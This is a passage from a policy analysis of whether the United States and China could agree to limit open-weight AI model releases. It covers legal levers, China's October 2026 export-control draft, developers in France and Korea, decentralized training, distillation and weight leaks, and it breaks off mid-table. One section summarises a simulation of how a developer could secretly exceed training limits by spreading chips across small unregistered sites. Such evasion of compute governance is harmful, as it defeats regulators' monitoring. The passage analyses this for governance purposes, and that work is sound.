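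American developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models. The conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection to developers that agree in return to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The aim is to increase the number of American open models, but the evaluations could also serve as a release threshold if developers had to withhold any model that failed.

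### Would barring Chinese models help?

Much of the pressure for restriction targets Chinese open models, not American ones. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on a trade blacklist in 2025, and Treasury Secretary Bessent later said the White House could sanction such companies. The administration also floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that the most straightforward option was to outlaw using the models, because stopping people from downloading them is so hard.

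A ban on Chinese models under emergency powers would again run into the exemption for informational materials, which covers imports as well as exports. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok partly for that reason. Congress later passed a law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. That suggests a ban on Chinese models would be more likely to survive in court if Congress enacted it. The ruling offers less support for restricting an American developer, because it relied heavily on TikTok's Chinese ownership and the data it collected about Americans.

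MacCarthy is right that a ban could have some effect in the United States. American law applies to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies that most people would need to run the largest open models. Ordinary businesses would obey the ban. A determined user could still get a copy from a foreign site and run it on their own hardware or a server rented abroad.

If Moonshot publishes a model from Beijing, an American ban doesn't remove it from servers in Singapore or São Paulo, or protect an American hospital from someone who runs the model there and attacks over the internet. NTIA warned in 2024 that the risks would persist if other capable countries didn't adopt similar restrictions.

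The June order illustrated how quickly foreign developers can offer alternatives when American models are withdrawn. According to another Lawfare article, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic withdrew its models, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one of Alibaba's. The order probably did not cause these releases, since the models must have been nearly finished already, but it gave their developers a selling point.

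Barring Americans from using Chinese models would still leave American developers free to release weights, so it would offer Beijing nothing in return for holding back Chinese releases. If Washington wants a mutual promise, it has to be able to restrain its own companies.

### A promise that outlasts a president

A president could make such a promise in an executive agreement, which needs no vote in Congress if it stays within powers the president already has. The promise could also take the form of a treaty or a statute that Congress passes in parallel with China's own measures.

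| | Who approves it | Can it stop an American developer? | How could a later president escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement | The president | Only through existing powers | By withdrawing |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Probably only once Congress passes a law to carry it out | By withdrawing, in practice without a Senate vote |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Yes, within the First Amendment | By getting Congress to repeal it, or by not enforcing it |

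A president can make or end an executive agreement quickly. Barack Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump left it three years later. Treaties are harder to make but not much harder to leave. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

The diffusion rule lost its effect through a press release. A statute is harder to repeal, but a president, who can't repeal it alone, can still decline to enforce it. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. After the Supreme Court upheld the law, Trump suspended enforcement for months by executive order.

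The most durable arrangement would probably combine a statute with an executive agreement. Congress would set a release threshold and give an agency the power to enforce it, and the president would promise China to use that power. To leave, a later president would have to break the agreement openly and either ignore the law or get it repealed. Congress could make leaving harder by allowing private lawsuits against developers that publish models above the threshold, so that enforcement did not depend entirely on the White House. The arrangement would fail if the courts found that the restriction violated the First Amendment, which neither a statute nor a treaty can override.

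A promise that lasted only one presidential term would still have some value, because four years without American releases above the threshold could give defenders time to prepare, provided that China and other countries also withheld such models. But the next president could let companies publish all the weights they had withheld, and no later president could undo the release.

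## Could Beijing stop Chinese developers from releasing weights, and would it?

Beijing could almost certainly stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights, and unlike Washington, it wouldn't risk losing a free-speech case. So far it hasn't chosen to. A draft rule from October 2026 would require a license for new open releases of the strongest Chinese models, but officials would grant it more or less automatically.

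### Which rules reach the weights?

Most Chinese AI regulation covers services for the public in mainland China. Under the main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules exempt anyone who develops a model without offering it to the mainland public, so a company that only posted weights on a foreign website would not have to file. But most large developers also run a chatbot in China and need the regulator's goodwill. A 2024 technical standard added some indirect pressure to file by directing companies that build a service on someone else's model to choose one with a filing.

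The Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying programs designed specifically for breaking into networks or stealing data. This ban would cover a model built only for hacking, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, even one that hacks as well as GLM-5.3, because most customers want such a model for ordinary programming. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, which backs research and calls for closer monitoring of risks but doesn't require permission to release anything.

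The rules on technology exports come closest to covering publication itself.

| Lever | What it covers | Does it reach publication of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules and filing | Services for the public in mainland China | No |
| Cybersecurity Law | Network security, and tools built specifically for attacks | Only for a dedicated hacking model |
| Export registration, in force since October 16, 2026 | Sales, licenses and changes of control that move listed technology abroad | Not by name, though companies have registered open releases |
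| Draft export catalogue | Technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license | Yes, with near-automatic approval |
| Informal pressure | Whatever officials choose | Yes |

### The October draft

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The proposal's annex, as translated in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), would require a license for any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

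The computation threshold is about 17 times what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so the thresholds for weights and ranking probably matter more for now. An article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), names three models above 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would qualify by its ranking instead. All three thresholds pick out the most advanced and therefore most valuable models, rather than measuring danger.

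A company's obligations depend on how the model leaves China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a company can still offer even its best model to foreigners through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send the model requests). Installing the model on a foreign customer's own computers counts as an export and needs a license. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's answers to reporters, a new open-source release would qualify for automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as close to instant. Technology that is already public would fall outside the catalogue.

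So a developer would face closer scrutiny for installing its best model at one bank in Dubai than for releasing it openly, even though the bank could then download it. That makes little sense as protection against misuse, but it makes more sense if the ministry mainly wants to keep foreign companies from acquiring valuable technology that its Chinese owners haven't published.

One part of the draft does address misuse. It would ban exports of 14 technologies outright, including AI-driven methods for generating and mutating malicious code, which the ministry said could endanger China and everyone else if non-state actors got hold of them. Automatic licensing presumably wouldn't help here, since companies can't export a banned technology at all. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that the proposal coincided with the release of GLM-5.3's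 weights. The name of the banned technology suggests purpose-built tools, but if officials ever applied the ban to general models that can write attacks, they could stop the release of a successor to GLM-5.3 completely.

Until the ministries finish the catalogue, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must state the recipient, the destination and the expected price on the form, details that suit a private deal much better than an open release. Yet Yuyuan Tantian, the account with ties to the state broadcaster, reported on October 23 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the same day that it had registered, according to Token Runner. Perhaps the companies'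 lawyers reasoned that an open license includes a license for use abroad. Registration gives officials advance notice of a release but doesn't require their approval.

American export rules leave a developer room to argue that publishing needs no permission. The Chinese draft would leave much less, because it would require a license for a first release, however easy the license is to get. To stop a release, the ministry would only have to end the automatic approval. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing isn't shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can. The comment period ended on November 15. The ministries had apparently not published a final version by early December, and no tighter restriction on open releases seems to have followed the draft.

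### Pressure without a rule

Officials can also pressure companies directly. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported in early July that authorities had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on topics including new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. It said concern about American models such as Mythos had made officials more eager to protect Chinese ones. Moonshot still published Kimi K3 later that month.

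The Chinese government can also put pressure on individuals. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. A founder who expects to need the government's approval for travel, a stock listing or a data center is unlikely to refuse a request to hold back a model, even if no law requires it.

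Moving abroad may not put a developer out of Beijing's reach. The startup Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Nanfengchuang, Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus declared itself independent again in August. Beijing acted through a formal review of foreign investment, and a sale, unlike a release of weights, can be reversed. But if the government could get Meta to give up a company in Singapore, it could surely stop Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, from releasing its weights.

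### Openness and control

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", in The Wire China's translation. Many people took this as a commitment to open weights regardless of the risks.

Webster, who edits DigiChina, argued in August that they had overlooked what the speech said about risk. Xi's next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech closed with a call to improve measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before today's language models existed. Webster concluded that the government wants both development and security, knows they can conflict, and hasn't decided how to balance them.

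The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, reflects the same tension. It treats the open release of foundation models as a source of risk, because a model's flaws spread to everything people build on it and criminals can more easily train harmful versions. Its remedies are mostly technical measures and better safety practice among developers. The framework is guidance, so a developer could ignore it without breaking the law.

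The reasons to keep releasing weights are strong. Alibaba's Qwen models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and Webster suggests that people who build on them may think better of China and send more business to Chinese cloud companies. Startups want the attention DeepSeek got from its 2025 release to help them attract investors and staff. They also have too few advanced chips to serve many users while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the models on their own chips. Cheap open models also undercut the American companies that benefit from the chip controls, which officials in Beijing may welcome for its own sake.

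Open models also support China's claim to be the country that shares AI. The October draft would give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, easier access to Chinese technology for building their own capabilities. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary also presents openness as good for safety, on the grounds that testing models takes far less computing power than training them and open weights let more countries test them. Having said this in public, Beijing would find it awkward to agree with Washington that only a few companies should hold the best models.

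Companies could also stop releasing weights without being told to. Alibaba kept the most powerful model of its Qwen 3.6 series closed. Webster thinks this was probably a business decision, because Alibaba owns a large cloud service and would rather sell access. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba published its top model again and, like Moonshot, asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue.

### What might change Beijing's mind?

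Webster considers four possible reasons for a halt and finds that none has yet been enough. The most commonly mentioned is a threat to Communist Party rule, which Webster thinks is the least likely. Anyone trying to reach a mass audience online in China must pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and Chinese models are trained to observe some political limits. Webster adds that the best models need expensive hardware, but the argument doesn't depend on that, since a dissident could rent the chips. A model wouldn't help with the harder task of reaching millions of people without being traced.

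Cyberattacks are a more likely reason for Beijing to stop releases. A released model as capable as Mythos could help criminals or hostile states attack Chinese systems. If a Chinese model caused a catastrophe elsewhere, Webster expects recriminations like those over the Covid pandemic. But Chinese networks were vulnerable before language models, and the American government already has stronger tools than any Chinese company has published. A release would make a difference only to attackers who have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and need just a better model. Webster isn't sure there are many of them. In the October draft, published two months after the article, the ministry used malicious code as its leading example, which suggests that officials take cyber risk more seriously than other risks.

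A biological or chemical danger could quickly change Beijing's thinking if someone showed, most convincingly in a laboratory, that a model had helped to make a new pathogen. That might get the leadership's attention when test scores don't. Even then, officials might demand better safeguards instead of stopping releases. The October draft would also ban the export of certain pathogen technologies, but it lists them under biomedicine, separately from AI.

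Finally, Beijing may be counting on the United States to encounter serious AI dangers first. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems are extraordinarily dangerous, the Americans, who are some months ahead, will probably find out first. Chinese officials could then block the next release, or learn from the American response and require a specific fix. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident might lead Beijing to stop only the most advanced releases.

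This plan could miss kinds of misuse that filters and account monitoring prevent on the leading American models. Such misuse might first appear with an open Chinese model, after thousands of people had downloaded it. The plan also gives no warning in any field where a Chinese model gets ahead, as Kimi K3 briefly did in front-end coding. And if the lag shrinks, officials have that much less time to react.

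Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in these models. That is probably right, but officials may not have examined each one. In its published answers about the October draft, the ministry said one reason for registration is to learn what technology companies want to export, which suggests that officials had not been getting this information routinely. Some of the earlier releases may have gone ahead because nobody asked a senior official. If so, they are weaker evidence of how Beijing would rule on a more dangerous model once companies have to declare it in advance.

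Forecasts of a crackdown have a poor record. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a shift in regulation might be imminent. The shift came three months later, but it made open releases one of the easiest kinds of export. Webster compares waiting for China to halt open releases to American scholars' long wait for it to become a democracy.

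### Who would pay for a mutual promise?

Beijing has more power than Washington to halt releases, and Chinese companies have more to lose from a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already choose to keep their best models closed. Under the cap of 155 points on Epoch's index in the April 2026 example, OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already above the cap. Moonshot, whose open Kimi K2.6 was at 151.6, would have had to hold back its next big improvement or find another way to make money from it.

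The American side would give up something too. Meta planned to publish a strong model, the Trump administration wants more American open models, and many American businesses save money by running Chinese ones. But the United States would lose less than China, and American developers would gain if their cheapest competitors had to stop publishing their models.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth b to each country in safety and costs it c in lost business and influence, and that Washington offers China concessions worth p to both sides. Beijing accepts if

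b(China) + p ≥ c(China)

and Washington makes the offer if

b(US) − c(US) ≥ p

The least Beijing would accept in return for stopping releases is therefore c(China) − b(China). That minimum would fall if Beijing came to fear its own companies' models more, which could happen suddenly after an accident, or if Chinese companies had an easier way to do without open releases.

Chips would provide that. Chinese startups publish weights partly because they are short of chips. With more chips, they could serve foreign customers through closed services, which the October draft would leave uncontrolled. Beijing's obvious request is therefore relief from American chip controls, which would also make the promise easier to keep. But this is the concession Washington least wants to make, because the same chips would help Chinese developers train stronger models and catch up.

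Beijing could instead demand that the agreement also limit training, fairly objecting that a cap on publishing weights alone leaves American companies free to build and sell whatever they like. A training limit would spread the burden more evenly, but it would require all the inspections that a promise about release avoids. Beijing might make a smaller request, such as access to the best American models for defending Chinese networks, along the lines of Triolo's "protective umbrella", or a promise not to ban Chinese models from the American market.

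Each side should avoid making concessions in return for what the other would do anyway. If Beijing already plans to keep its strongest models in China, as the July talks hinted, it could ask Washington for concessions in return for that policy. Beijing would likewise gain little from an American promise that OpenAI and Anthropic will continue to keep their weights private. Nanfengchuang describes the export catalogue as a bargaining chip in talks on AI governance. The ministry could offer to refuse licenses for models above an agreed level, or it could remind countries that depend on Chinese models that the supply might stop.

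The same powers make it harder for Beijing to deny responsibility. If an American company published a model above an agreed cap, Washington could plausibly say it had tried to stop the release but lacked the legal authority. Beijing could hardly say this about Moonshot or Alibaba. Once the catalogue takes effect, a major open release would normally come with a registration or a license, and the American side would reasonably treat the license as permission. That makes a Chinese promise more informative than an American one, because a breach by a large company would almost certainly mean that Beijing had decided to allow it, or at least decided not to check. Beijing therefore also has a reason to be wary of signing, since it would get the blame for every breach.

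Beijing would still have some excuses for failing to stop a release. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so Beijing could say that a developer had misread the thresholds, and a top-ten ranking is easy to dispute. A small laboratory might publish without registering. A team might train its model in Singapore with foreign money, which is harder to police than a sale to Meta. Either government could also claim that the weights had been stolen.

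## Who could still release capable models outside a US–China agreement?

If every American and Chinese developer obeyed an agreed release threshold, the best new open-weight model would come from another country, most likely France. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have developers that publish large models, and groups of volunteers have started to train models together over the internet. People without the means to train a model can modify, imitate or steal an existing one.

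### Developers in other countries

The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on October 29, 2026. Mistral trained the model, which has about a trillion weights, from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers (Franzen 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said the cluster's size was 10 megawatts (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The satellite search described earlier missed every site smaller than 10 megawatts. If the chips ran at 20 to 40 percent of their rated speed, the training took between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about two to three times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

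Mistral published these scores when it released the weights:

| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 41% | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough for a project to accept) | 19.7% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding, reproducing and fixing flaws) | 51% | 36% | 41% | 57% |

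Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but it trails models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi on the cyber index in Mistral's own announcement. Results depend heavily on the test used, since Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking, while it comes last of the four on Mistral's index. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that several closed models score near zero on one part of the index because they refuse the task, so a high score partly reflects a model's willingness to attempt it.

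Large 4 is weaker overall. It scores 26 on Artificial Analysis's general index, tenth of the 23 models compared and behind the leading Chinese open models. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that an earlier version had also trailed models from four Chinese companies, though it was still the best from outside the United States and China.

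A halt to American and Chinese releases would therefore have done very little to keep coding ability from the public. A halt beginning in September would have withheld GLM-5.3, but Mistral would have released a model with about the same coding ability before the end of October. The halt would have made a larger difference to general ability, though probably not for long, since Mistral raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28 to 41 percent with three more weeks of training.

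South Korea is the other serious source of large open models. Its government runs a competition to develop a national model, and by the end of July 2026 all four remaining teams had put their weights on Hugging Face. The largest model, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, has 750 billion weights, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion (Seo (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). Both licenses let anyone modify, sell and redistribute the models. In August the government cut the field to three, dropping the startup Motif despite its strong benchmark results (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

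LG reported that K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 94.4 on a test of understanding long documents, against 71.5 for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (Kwon and Seo (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*). But Z.ai had released a newer model, GLM-5.2, six weeks earlier. The Korean models are probably some way behind the best Chinese ones, though South Korea's government is funding several teams at once and has a good chance of narrowing the gap.

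The other candidates are much smaller. K2 Think V2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, has 70 billion weights. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes India's Sarvam 30B among the notable releases of early 2026, but that model has only about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3. Models of this size matter for people with modest hardware, but they are unlikely to set the capability floor.

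Developers outside the US and China vary in how much they depend on Chinese base models. The first K2 Think, released in September 2025, was a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to Dataconomy (2025). Four months later, the university announced that it had replaced Qwen with its own base model (MBZUAI, 2026). LG says that Korean researchers did all the design and training of K-EXAONE 2.0. Rio de Janeiro's city government still used an Alibaba base model for the model it published in June.

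Nearly all developers depend on American chips. Mistral uses Nvidia chips, the Korean government supports its teams with Nvidia B200s, and the Abu Dhabi university works with the American chipmaker Cerebras.

These developers also have customers who want weights that no foreign government can take away. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" is the top request from banks, manufacturers and other regulated companies, many of which remember Washington's June order cutting off Anthropic's models. A US–China agreement that removed new American and Chinese open models from the market would give these customers another reason to choose Mistral.

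### How training over the internet works

Ordinary training keeps thousands of chips in constant contact. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. All the groups then average their results, update their copies and start on the next batch. Each exchange includes a number for every weight, so it is practical only over the very fast connections inside or between data centers. Epoch AI calculated that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

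In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the other sites only the total change to its weights since their last exchange, usually compressed. The sites average these changes and continue from the result. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) found that such methods often reduce the required communication by a factor of 500. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, were on several continents and exchanged updates about every 38 minutes.

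A large company can use the method to combine several of its own data centers, and volunteers can use it to pool machines that none of them controls centrally. Kryś and colleagues call the first "distributed" and the second "decentralized", because they cause different problems for a regulator. A regulator can order a company to stop, but a true peer-to-peer network would run without a coordinator, with its machines checking one another's work and replacing any that dropped out. No project had built such a network by July 2025.

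The largest training run identified in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) produced Covenant-72B, which its makers announced in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, about a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. According to Clark's *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants helped train it, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70 contributors, perhaps because some joined and left. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, the model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was then more than two and a half years old.

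Volunteers are years behind the frontier. The network behind Covenant planned a trillion-weight training run for later in 2026, and the company 0G says it has tested a rival method at 107 billion weights. Both efforts are still far from a finished model that people want to use.

Most participants in Covenant-72B needed data-center chips. The startup Pluralis Research tried the harder task of using mostly consumer graphics cards, and described the result in *Agora* (2026). It divided a model with 8.6 billion weights among 330 machines, so that none had to hold all of it, and trained it over 40 days at 63 percent of the efficiency of a normal data center. But the run used only about 2.6 × 10²² operations. The same machines would need roughly 25 years to match the computation behind Kimi K2.5.

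Less mature methods would further reduce the burden on each machine. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) had each machine train one block of a model independently. Their experiments used very small models, and in simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived in time.

### Could a rich developer hide a training run?

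Rahman's simulation concerns a different kind of outsider, a well-funded developer that wants to secretly break a limit on training. The developer spreads its chips over many sites, none more powerful than 16 H100s, because the strictest published proposal would let sites of that size go unregistered. The sites have ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and the developer has up to two years to finish training while inspectors look for them.

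The simulation estimates how much computation in a normal data center would produce an equally good model:

C(quality) = C × η × χ

C is the number of operations the chips actually perform. The factor η is the share that remains useful after losses from infrequent exchanges, compression, and averaging copies that have diverged. The factor χ is a further penalty for training a smaller model for longer than is efficient, which the developer has to do because small sites lack the memory for a large one.

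For 34 sites with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each, C is about 2.7 × 10²⁵, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁴, slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The hardware would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as for a single data center. Costs then rise steeply because the losses grow with the number of sites. A run that counted as 10²⁶ operations before the penalty for model size would need 4,706 sites and cost $3.8 billion.

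Rahman concludes that a determined developer could break every existing or proposed limit on training by spreading the work across sites too small to be registered. Monitoring internet traffic wouldn't help much, because the sites need less bandwidth than an average American household has and can disguise the data they exchange. Tracking chips would help considerably, especially in combination with informants, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work, because training across scattered sites takes more chips.

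This is a good reason to doubt training limits that rely on spotting large buildings, but the figures are uncertain. Most of the loss estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, and the simulation extends them to models and networks many times larger. Covenant-72B did better than the simulation assumed, which suggests its estimates aren't too optimistic at that size. But the simulation also assumes that the developer never runs out of good training text, and that none of the hundreds of people who would install and maintain the machines reports the project.

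The two-year schedule also makes sense only if an agreement is working. Rahman calculates that, at today's pace of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months does worse than one that starts later with better chips and methods. A long secret run would be worthwhile if a treaty slowed everyone else down.

A developer in a country outside the agreement could build an ordinary data center, as Mistral did, and wouldn't need to train over many small sites. That method is useful mainly to people whose own government has signed and to groups that can't afford a data center. Kryś and colleagues expect that volunteers would matter more if the usual publishers of open weights stopped releasing them, which is what an agreement would call for.

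### Starting from someone else's model

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one from scratch, because they can modify weights that are already public. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, suit scattered machines because they need less communication between machines than the original training does. Mistral improved a model substantially with three weeks of reinforcement learning, although few outsiders have a cluster like Mistral's.

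Developers outside an agreement could still gain capabilities through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one and doesn't require access to its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Beijing could restrain all three companies, but a developer in another country could use the same methods on the best American models if the agreement let American companies keep selling access to them.

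Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had not published. These models weren't dangerous, and the leading laboratories have since improved their security. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a model normally creates many copies of its weights on many chips, and that the developer is better placed than any outsider to take one secretly. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. If a small group had received stolen weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but couldn't be sure they had succeeded.

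The scale of actual misuse is hard to establish. Maier reports that Mistral saw some cyber misuse of Large 4 and is adjusting its safeguards, but doesn't give the number of cases. Mistral can see only what happens on its own service, so the lack of figures is weak evidence about how often people misuse downloaded copies.

### What cheaper training changes

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, as researchers find better methods. That range is enormous, but even the low end matters. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a group that has c operations available and needs C must wait

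T = ln(C/c) / ln r

years. For a group able to repeat Covenant-72B's run and hoping to match Kimi K2.5, C/c is about 12. It would wait about seven months if r is 60, and two years and three months if r is 3. In Rahman's scenario of a strict treaty that also slows research, r is 1.5, and the wait is about six years.

The low estimates of progress seem more realistic for volunteers, who would have to learn methods that leading laboratories increasingly keep secret. Still, this progress helps every kind of outsider. A country can reach a given level of capability with a smaller cluster, a secret training run needs fewer sites, and someone modifying a public model can do more with the same rented chips. The computation that a dollar spent on chips buys is also growing by about 37 percent a year.

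An agreement that limited only the release of weights wouldn't slow developers' search for more efficient training methods. The regime Barnett outlines for restraining AI would therefore restrict both training and some research, including work on training efficiency. For now, Barnett asks governments only to keep that option open, through steps such as tracking chips. Restricting research would give governments more time, but it would require much more intrusive monitoring than limiting releases.

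### Would two signatures be enough?

The United States and China might still not need anyone else to sign. Barnett argues that they dominate both AI development and world politics, so each could plausibly bring in its allies. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and American data centers hold most of them. Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful method that volunteers invent.

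Chips are the strongest means of pressure, and withholding them would be far more effective if Washington and Beijing did it together than if either did it alone. Washington could refuse to license new chips for a company that published models above the agreed threshold, or for its whole country. The company could then turn to Huawei, but if Beijing refused too, much as suppliers of nuclear and missile technology have coordinated their exports, it would have almost nowhere else to buy chips.

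But a refusal would only stop Mistral from building a much larger cluster. It could still train another model on the cluster it already owns. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, in two years that cluster could train a model that would take nine such clusters today.

The two governments also don't control the whole supply chain, so Washington would be threatening to withhold chips from the countries it relies on to produce them. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. ASML is also one of Mistral's largest shareholders.

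Other kinds of pressure are weaker:

- Cloud companies could refuse to serve a developer. This would hurt startups that rent their chips, but Mistral has its own data centers.
- Washington could order Hugging Face to remove a model. Large 4 and the Korean models are all there, so fewer people would find them, but a French or Korean site could host them instead.
- Chinese developers could stop publishing base models. Anyone who builds on Qwen would still have the existing versions, and the Abu Dhabi university replaced Qwen within months.
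- Both countries could ban foreign models that break the threshold. That would cost Mistral some customers, though many of its likeliest ones are in Europe.

Pressure can also backfire, because every time Washington cuts off a customer, other countries have more reason to pay for their own models and data centers. Mistral was still using the June order as a sales argument in October, months after Washington had lifted it.

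Persuasion looks more promising, at least in Europe. Rahman notes that the European Union already requires safety evaluations, including tests by people trying to make the model misbehave, for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rough estimate above, Large 4 meets or exceeds that threshold. Mistral also planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before releasing the weights. A common threshold would be a smaller step for Europe than for a country with no such law, but Europe would expect a say in where it was set. South Korea, which is spending public money on open models, would also expect something in return.

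Barnett warns that the plan gets harder as more countries become capable of advanced development, since each must be satisfied, and as fewer countries align clearly with Washington or Beijing. For now, perhaps only France and South Korea, outside the US and China, have developers near the level of the best Chinese open models. An agreement that included those two and the rest of the European Union would cover almost everyone who could soon publish a model stronger than today's.

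A US–China agreement wouldn't cover people who modify, distill or steal models, or a government already under such heavy sanctions that more would do little to deter it. Chip controls limit how much further these actors can develop a model, but they do little to stop anyone from running it, because that takes only a server or two.

Even a few outside releases could undermine an agreement politically. If Mistral published a model that Moonshot and Meta weren't allowed to match, both companies would lose customers to Mistral, and the public would be little safer. They would then have a strong case for their governments to raise the threshold or abandon it.

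## What happened when states tried to limit technologies that had already spread?

Governments have often tried to limit technologies that were already widespread, and a few of those limits have lasted for decades. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that states find it harder to agree on arms control for dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian uses, when those uses look alike and when the technology is used throughout the economy.

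Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the uses look alike, each side needs closer monitoring to catch cheating.

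Integration is how widely armed forces and businesses use a technology, and it determines how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector at a nuclear plant finds out little about the country's tanks or car industry, but one who examines satellites may learn how its army navigates and chooses targets.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
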